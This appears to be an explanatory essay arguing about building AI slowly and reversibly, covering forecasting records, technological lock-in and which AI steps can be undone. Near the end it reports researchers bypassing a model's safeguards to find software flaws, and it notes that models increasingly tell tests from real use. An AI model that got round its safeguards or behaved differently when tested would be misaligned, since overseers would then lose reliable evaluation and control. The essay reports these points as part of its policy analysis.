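# Deep uncertainty about technology and the case for building AI more slowly and reversibly

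## What does the argument claim?

Supporters of building artificial intelligence (AI) slowly and reversibly argue that when a society does not know what a technology will do to it, it should move slowly enough to notice its mistakes and keep the power to correct them. Someone who thinks AI will probably do great good can also accept this argument, as long as they allow that they may be wrong and that some errors would be permanent.

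The idea is older than computers. In 1872 the English novelist Samuel Butler imagined a scholar who did not fear existing machines but was alarmed at how fast they were changing, and who wanted the movement "checked while we can still check it". *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), quotes the passage and treats the idea mathematically. By then the idea had prominent backers. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on Catholic social teaching, Pope Leo XIV (2026) asked for a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, wrote that society may need "the option to buy time".

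### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this.

1. Nobody can reliably foresee the effects of AI. The question that tests this is how far anyone can predict the course of a technology.
2. Some steps with AI are irreversible. Here one has to ask why technologies become hard to change, and which steps in AI people could in fact take back.
3. Time brings knowledge or protection that people can act on. That turns on whether people discover harms by waiting or by using.
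4. A slower pace keeps more choices open. It may not if rivals refuse to slow down, and the history of other technologies that societies slowed is evidence either way.
5. What a slower pace gains exceeds what delay costs. Testing this takes an account of the costs and dangers of delay, and also a theory of how to decide about irreversible steps, with probabilities and without them.

The conclusion is that societies should build AI more slowly and reversibly. What this would mean in practice depends on how people could control the pace of AI development and who gets to take part in it.

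The conclusion depends on all five premises. If people could foresee the effects of AI, they could plan for them and go at whatever speed the plan required. If every step were reversible, they could try things and undo the ones that failed. And if waiting brought nothing useful, a five-year delay would only postpone the same uninformed choice.

Premise 3 is open to doubt. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) argues that governments deciding whether to use AI face a kind of uncertainty that they cannot expect time or new information to resolve. More information can settle doubts about the facts, but not necessarily doubts about what is possible or where the problem begins and ends. If most uncertainty about AI is of these latter kinds, a slower pace would add less to people's knowledge than its supporters suppose. But the premise concerns protection as well as knowledge. Time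 also lets people build institutions and do safety research, as Koh and Sanguanmoo point out, and that would help even if nobody's forecasts improved.

Their model helps show how the premises fit together. A firm decides, period by period, how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and at the start nobody knows which. Scaling up increases the benefit if the technology is good and the harm if it is bad. The firm can raise the level or hold it, but can never lower it. News about the technology comes both from scaling up and from the passage of time. If the firm stops short of the level that looks best today, it gives up some benefit should the technology prove good, but it can halt at a lower level than it would otherwise have reached if bad news comes next period. Economists call this gain option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

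The model doesn't show whether AI is like this, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume premise 2, that the level never falls. Delay also has a downside in the model, since later benefits count for less than earlier ones. How much restraint is worthwhile therefore depends on how bad the bad case is and how soon the news comes.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the same trade as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. Premise 5 is that this trade is worthwhile for AI. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because the earlier ones also fit many technologies that few people now wish had been slowed. The telephone, one of Nordström's examples, had social effects that nobody foresaw, and it would have been hard to remove once everyone had one.

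### Risk and deep uncertainty

Premise 1 is stronger than the truism that the future is uncertain. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, or can estimate them. A fire insurer, for example, cannot tell which house will burn, but can use records of thousands of houses to estimate roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can't make such estimates, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count.

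Keynes (1937) drew much the same distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. He treated the odds at roulette as known and life expectancy as only slightly uncertain. He wrote that "We simply do not know" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years' time or the obsolescence of a new invention.

Deep uncertainty is a later and wider term. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied it to situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the world works, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. An eighteen-year-old choosing a trade for life may face all three. She does not know what will decide which trades survive or how likely each is to survive, and she cannot be sure what she will care about at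 fifty.

Deep uncertainty includes cases where people cannot agree, so AI experts can be deeply uncertain as a group even though each has a confident forecast, if the forecasts conflict and nobody can show whose model is right. A group can also know quite a lot and still be deeply uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on predictions of when AI will match people across most intellectual work, records that reasonable experts still disagree on substantive grounds. They disagree even though several independent methods now give earlier dates than before and the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates has narrowed.

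Calling a situation deeply uncertain does not settle what to do. Knight thought that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act in a single, isolated decision, since they put a rough number on their opinion and act on that. Keynes also observed, less approvingly, that practical people have to act and so behave as if they had properly calculated the advantages and probabilities. Supporters of building AI more slowly therefore still have to explain why missing probabilities should make anyone more cautious.

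### What counts as an irreversible step

In one sense, everything is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and loses those working hours forever. Delay is irreversible in the same sense, since putting off an oil project for five years means nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. People who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up can therefore both correctly call the other side's mistake irreversible, so the word alone doesn't help in choosing between them.

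It works better to define an irreversible step more narrowly, as one that people cannot undo, or can undo only with so much expense, effort or delay that undoing it is not a real choice. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm gives the example of flour spilled on a kitchen floor. Most of it is easy to clean up, and although the last particles are almost impossible to find, it would be odd to call the spill irreversible because of them.

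Whether a change counts as reversible also depends on the timescale. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, distinguished changes that are final in every sense, such as extinction, from changes that are irreversible only relative to some span of time or space. Of the 91 scientific articles they found that made substantive use of the terms, about three-quarters gave no definition. The same vagueness is a danger in arguments about AI. If a profession disappears and takes thirty years to rebuild, a historian may call the loss reversible, but a patient who needs a practitioner next spring will not. Timing makes caution difficult in another way, because people often learn what is wrong with a technology only when it has become hard to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

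Co-construction means that a technology and a society shape each other. For example, cars spread towns out, which then made cars hard to do without. As a proposal, co-construction means deliberately sharing that shaping with the people affected. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope linked slowing down to the chance for communities to "participate and ask questions".

### Three speeds

People who talk about slowing AI may mean slowing its development, release or adoption. Development means making more capable systems. A company releases a system when it lets outsiders use it. Firms, schools, governments and ordinary people adopt the system when they make it part of what they do.

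Development, release and adoption can each slow without the others. A company can slow release by keeping its stronger models from the public while it continues to train them. A hospital can wait a year before using a model already on sale in patient care, and developers and other hospitals don't have to wait with it. A limit on training more capable models would slow development, but existing models would stay on the market and businesses would keep finding uses for them, probably for years.

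Writers on the subject mean different things by speed. *Pacing the Frontier* raises concerns about development, particularly about AI that automates AI research. Nordström writes about adoption by public bodies. Koh and Sanguanmoo use a single number for how far a firm has developed or deployed a technology. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it means their result does not show which of the two to restrain.

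Whether to slow research, release or adoption depends on where the harm would arise. Slowing release would not help prevent a company from losing control of a system inside its own laboratory. Slower release or adoption may be enough if the danger is that millions of people come to rely on a system with a hidden fault, and research could then continue at full speed. The three speeds affect one another, since revenue from current users helps pay for training future systems, but a proposal to slow AI is still largely incomplete until it specifies which of them to slow.

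### Slower without being more reversible, and the reverse

The conclusion recommends building AI both slowly and reversibly, but these are separate recommendations, because a reversible decision may not need to be slow. Amazon, for example, tells its managers to make decisions quickly when they are easy to reverse ("two-way doors") and to save methodical care for those that aren't ("one-way doors").

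A pilot project can be reversible without being slow. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) is an economic model of a firm that wants to use AI while AI is improving fast. The firm can deploy a system across the business now, but then it cannot recover the cost of installing it. It can wait, which keeps the choice open, but then it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices. Or it can start a small pilot now and leave the large commitment for later. With a pilot, the firm starts as early as it would with full deployment and stays nearly as free to change course as if it had waited. This holds only if the firm has a credible right to stop, its possible loss is limited, and it still has a genuine decision to make at the end. Many pilots fail the last condition because everyone involved already knows that the full system is coming.

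Climate change is an example of slowness without reversibility. People have added greenhouse gases to the air gradually, over generations, but Sunstein notes that some of those gases stay there for centuries.

Building AI slowly does not by itself make it possible to reverse course. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep control of the AI they use, defines retained option value as the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed its resources. This requires a way for evidence of a problem to reach a responsible authority, and an authority with the power to change the contract or the practice. A ministry could spend ten years carefully installing an AI system and still have neither. So premise 4, that a slower pace keeps more choices open, holds when people use the extra time to keep alternatives available, but it is not true by definition.

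### Rival conclusions

Many people agree that nobody can foresee where AI will lead but still reject building it slowly. Some say that people learn what a technology does only by building and using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo gave this view some support in June 2026, when they judged that a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, partly because continued scaling had taught people so much. Others say that society should hurry, because people will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure sooner, and those deaths cannot be reversed. A third group wants to stop altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states halt development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because no reliable method predicts when AI will become dangerous.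 Still others take no position on speed and prefer measures that would be useful in almost any future, such as the evaluation standards and monitoring that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends.

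## How far can the course of a technology be predicted?

According to premise 1, nobody can reliably foresee the effects of AI. How true that is depends on what people are trying to foresee. Forecasters have predicted the cost of technologies fairly well and the dates of AI milestones poorly. There is hardly any agreed record of how well they have predicted AI's effects on society.

### Why technologies surprise people

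The course of a technology is hard to predict partly because people settle on uses the inventor did not expect to matter most. In *The Phonograph and Its Future* (1878), Thomas Edison listed ten uses for his new machine for recording sound. He put dictating letters first and music, the use that later built an industry, fourth.

Forecasts can also change the course of a technology, because people act on them. Chip makers used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a planning target, which helped make it true. A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down, and they called for a pause. If companies take that advice and AI does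 not reach that level in 2027, nobody will know whether it would have done so without the pause.

Small early events can also matter a great deal. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, with equal probability, anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the first few draws largely decide where. Even someone who understood the process perfectly could not predict the final share at the start. A technology behaves a little like this if each new user makes it more attractive to the next.

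The sociologist Perrow (1984), in *Normal Accidents*, argued that some systems are hard to predict because their parts, including their operators, interact in ways nobody planned. These systems are also so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. His theory helps identify which systems will have strange accidents, but it can't predict which accident will happen or when. It is also a poor guide to how often they happen, since aircraft carriers fit his description, yet other sociologists have found them remarkably safe.

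### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, offered something closer to a proof. It runs as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper defended it by arguing that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. A physicist who predicted the full content of general relativity in 1900 would already have had the theory, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. Popper thought that a calculating machine could not work out its own future results before reaching them either.

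This seems right about the content of discoveries, but it rules out less than step 3 suggests. Popper himself allowed that economists could predict what tends to happen under given conditions. People can also predict that a discovery will come, or roughly when, without knowing what it will be.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur, is a good example. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), but they had no proof until Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released one in November 2026 in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Popper's argument explains why nobody could have written out that proof in advance, but not why the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.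 Whether people can forecast dates has to be judged from their past forecasts.

### Costs and performance

Technology forecasts have the best record on costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected historical data on 53 technologies and used hindcasting to test a simple forecasting rule. Hindcasting means making a forecast from a past date, using only data from before that date, and comparing it with what happened. The rule was a generalised Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, with a different percentage for each technology.

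They treated cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, part of which carries over into the next year. Without the carry-over, the expected squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from slight error in the estimated trend, which throws the forecast off further with each year ahead.

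With five past changes, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one. If next year's forecast is usually off by about 10%, the ten-year forecast will be off by about 60%. Carry-over between years makes the errors larger still. But the errors for many technologies fitted one distribution, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. This is close to what Knight meant by risk. It also avoids Popper's argument, because the forecaster doesn't need to know which inventions will bring the cost down.

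Forecasting a technology's price from its past costs requires a technology that has lasted long enough to leave a cost record, and a good price forecast does not show what people will do with the technology once it is cheap. Agreement between forecasting methods also adds little confidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on total production to date. The two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

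Human judgement does not obviously improve on such trends. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions with known answers and found that individual participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Participants were too hopeful about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

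### Dates of AI milestones

The same participants underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. One such miss could be chance, but across four AI tests the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of only 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

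The institute later set up a standing panel of experts, called LEAP. In August and September 2025 it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The more optimistic experts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. One less optimistic expert cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

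OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. As Williams reports, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

These forecasts were not quite as bad as they look, because some of the low numbers reflected the prize's rules. The panel's question required official acceptance of the solution, which cannot come until two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put only 2% on 2027 for this reason, but 40% on 2030.

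Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, do not have this complication. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Several members of the expert panel had cited scores below 10% on this test when they explained their Millennium forecasts. The 5% and 97.6% scores are not strictly comparable, because a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 38% on the earlier version.

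People who follow AI closely can predict its progress much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI, with the outcomes.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
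| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, but the two forecasts about the world outside the tests were off by factors of about two and three.

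Forecasts of the larger milestones are much less stable. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecasters' expected dates had hardly changed. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, largely because AI was doing some of the work. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. On November 10, all of the group's forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of its arriving before 2029. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (*'I was seriously wrong'*, Nextgov/FCW, 2026).

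METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. So the forecasters were unsure how fast AI was moving at the time, as well as where it would go.

Other experts expect much slower progress. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming it happens this century. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is in some ways a higher bar. The panel answered before METR's report was published, and some members may have since changed their minds, but a gap of more than twenty years is hard to explain by timing or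 definitions.

### Effects on society

Correctly predicting when a new capability will arrive is not enough to predict how it will affect people. Researchers still disagree about how AI has affected young workers' jobs, years after it came into wide use. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

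These findings come from different countries and measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but they leave the cause unsettled. The panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some members blamed AI for the drop, and others blamed the wider economy. To settle the matter, economists would need to know how many young people firms would have hired without AI, which nobody can observe directly. If experts can't agree about an effect that may already have happened, their forecasts of later effects deserve little confidence.

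### Do the errors run in one direction?

A sceptic about premise 1 can reply that forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI, and that this is itself information, because people can correct for forecasts that are regularly too late by moving them earlier. There is a good deal of evidence for the pattern. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

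The reply has some force, but these errors are not independent. They nearly all come from the same few years of AI progress, so one unexpectedly fast period produces errors in many forecasts.

People who expected fast progress have also overshot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions by public figures as misses. All four were too bold, including one that radiologists would become obsolete. This is a tiny sample of attention-grabbing claims, but it suggests that the right way to correct a forecast depends on who made it.

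The pattern also mostly concerns what AI can do, rather than the effects of those capabilities. It does not show in which direction forecasts about jobs or politics are likely to be wrong. But it does mean that a plan relying on a long warning period before very capable AI arrives is riskier than most expert forecasts suggest.

### How deep the uncertainty is

Forecasters do well on many ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasting questions and market contracts. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Questions about costs and next year's test scores are similar to these ordinary questions, and the uncertainty about them is fairly shallow.

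The arrival of AI that surpasses human experts is hard to predict because it will happen at most once and informed people disagree about which trends to extrapolate. This fits Lempert and colleagues' definition of deep uncertainty. The uncertainty about social effects is deeper, because economists do not yet agree on a model of even the recent past.

Forecasters' track records have not so far settled such disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100. Premise 1 is well supported for the long-run effects of AI, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do next year. How to choose without agreed probabilities is a separate problem.

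## Why do technologies become hard to change, and which steps in AI can be undone?

According to premise 2, some steps with AI are irreversible. Many others can clearly be undone, since companies replace AI models all the time. To judge the rest, it helps to know how technologies become hard to change, a question scholars studied long before most people worried about AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

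David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why technologies become hard to change in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but usually don't know enough about its harms to justify the trouble. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious decades later, whole towns depended on driving.

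Young technologies are still changing, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that their effects become evident only once people use them widely and build them into social and economic life. Building them in also makes them harder to change, so people learn what a technology does as it becomes harder to control.

The dilemma describes a tendency, with exceptions. Croy observes that people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908. Sometimes people know about a harm early and still fail to act. Companies began putting lead in petrol in the 1920s, and public health experts warned against it almost at once. But the leading authority on lead, Robert Kehoe, produced findings that led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) uses this case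 to illustrate another of Collingridge's concerns, that a few experts can dominate a field and shield a technology from criticism. More time would not have helped much with lead unless critics had also gained more influence.

### What makes a decision correctable

Collingridge concluded that people should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into making decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it quickly and at little expense. He wanted societies to proceed by trial and error, in small steps.

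According to Genus and Stirling, he also listed signs that a technology will be hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The biggest AI data centres fit the description fairly well, although their owners can switch the chips to other computing work.

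Croy has a good objection to this advice. Keeping a technology correctable means paying for monitoring and for maintaining alternatives. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the goal might be urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy concludes that developers should pursue some correctable options, but that not every technology has to be correctable.

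Collingridge's partial answer was that people can judge how flexible a system is by looking at the system alone. This seems right. Anyone can see that a company can delete a private AI model more easily than it can recall a million downloaded copies, without forecasting what either would do. But deciding how much benefit to give up for the more reversible choice requires at least a rough forecast of how bad the mistakes might be.

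### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes a modern version of the problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems are improving rapidly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

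Regulations, like technologies, can become hard to change. Once firms have paid to comply with a safety rule and an agency has hired staff to enforce it, both may defend the rule even if it turns out to be useless. Early regulation is therefore not necessarily the reversible choice.

Two of the report's findings suggest that the dilemma is unusually severe for AI. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, and AI had been adopted faster than the personal computer. That leaves less time after a system's release before people depend on it. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release may miss dangerous abilities. A slower pace would help with rapid adoption but would not by itself make the tests more reliable.

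### How lock-in works

Lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use because leaving it has become too difficult or expensive, even if people know of a better alternative. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how sensible individual choices can produce lock-in. Suppose two technologies, A and B, each become more useful as more people adopt them. B starts out worse but improves faster.

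| Earlier users of that technology | Value of A to the next user | Value of B to the next user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A slightly better for the second person, while B is still worth 4, so the second person chooses A too, and so does everyone after that. Each person chose what was worth more to them at the time, but after 100 people A is worth 20 to the next user, whereas B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead.

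A government could break the pattern by paying people to choose B until it is as good as A. At the start, it would have to pay the first person 6, the second 5.7 and so on for 20 people, which comes to 63. If it waits until A has 100 users, A is worth 20 to a newcomer. The first payment is then 16, the government has to pay 54 people, and the total is about 435, almost seven times as much. This illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, because acting is cheapest before anyone has used B, when nobody can know that it would improve faster.

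A company that owned B and understood its potential could prevent lock-in even here by paying the 63 itself and recovering the money later, much as AI companies sell services at a loss while they build up a market. The model therefore works best for technologies that nobody owns or whose potential nobody can see.

Besides benefits that grow with use, lock-in also comes from capital that people cannot get back. Suppose a firm has spent $10 billion on a data centre that earns $1.5 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. The firm would not build it again, since recovering the cost would take twenty years, but it will keep running it, because closing it would mean giving up $500 million a year. Organised interests add to the lock-in, because the firm's owners, its suppliers and the town that taxes it all have reasons to lobby against closure.

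Technologies also become hard to change because of the skills and equipment that complement them. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger, in an essay for the OECD, apply this to AI research. Today's AI relies on deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data. It became practical partly because manufacturers had developed graphics chips for computer games, and without those chips another approach might have become dominant. Once deep learning was ahead, firms and universities invested in the data, software and training that suited it. An analysis of about 100,000 AI papers found that the range of topics widened from the late 2000s, then stagnated and began to narrow from the mid-2010s.

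Mateos-Garcia and Klinger feared premature lock-in to a limited technique, but they allowed that researchers might just have stopped wasting effort on dead ends. It is hard to call the choice a bad one given what deep learning has since achieved in mathematics, but nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money.

### Reactors and keyboards

Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water for cooling, a design known as light water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced its lead to the United States Navy, which chose it for submarines. When the American government wanted a civilian reactor quickly in the 1950s, engineers already knew the naval design. Manufacturers then sold light-water plants at fixed prices that lost them money, and gained experience with each plant. Cowan thought that a gas-cooled or heavy-water design might well have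 proved better, but engineers never gained as much experience with any rival.

The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited wartime Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

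Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found the Navy experiments badly designed and thought that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved less than QWERTY typists who got more practice. QWERTY may have lasted because it was about as good as the alternative.

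Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished two ways people get stuck with an inferior technology. In the first, they could have known better and done something about it at the time. Economists should worry about these cases, but Liebowitz and Margolis thought them rare. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, regret it later, and find that switching would cost more than it is worth. Premise 2 requires only cases of the second kind, and even Liebowitz and Margolis accept that these happen. Their work is still a reason not to assume that people are trapped whenever they keep using something old.

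### AI steps in order of reversibility

The table below ranks the main steps in AI from easiest to hardest to undo. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

| Step | What undoing it would take | How far people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model and not releasing it | Deleting the weights | Almost fully, unless someone has copied them or the model has already acted outside the company |
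| Offering a model as a hosted service | Switching off access | Within hours, except for what users have already done with it |
| Letting users grow attached to a model | Moving them to another one | Usually within months, with some distress |
| Building AI into firms and government | Finding every use, replacing it and retraining staff | Over months or years |
| Letting human skills lapse | Retraining people while someone can still teach them | Over years, or perhaps never if the teachers have gone |
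| Releasing a model's weights | Recovering every copy | Not in practice, though better models may make the old one unimportant |
| Publishing a method | Getting everyone who knows it to forget it | Hardly at all |
| Losing human control | Using power that people no longer have | By definition, not by any means that people still control |

The order of the middle rows is a rough judgement, because individual cases vary. A small firm can drop an AI tool in an afternoon, and some people grieve for a long time after losing a chatbot.

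### Withdrawing a model

Even steps that are easy to undo require preparation. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that people should be able to reverse the way an AI system evolves. For example, a system that changes with use could store earlier versions so that its operators can return to one if it develops badly. Operators would also have to monitor the system closely enough to notice when that happens.

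In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw an AI model that was already in public use. On June 9 it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 pm on June 12 barring all foreign nationals from both models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models were not affected.

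The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (also reported in Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

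So a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours and bring it back within weeks. If the order was a mistake, as Anthropic maintained, that mistake was fairly reversible too. But this was an easy case because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and they could fall back on an older model. Withdrawing a model after three years of use would be much harder, and switching off a model never undoes a cyberattack already carried out with it.

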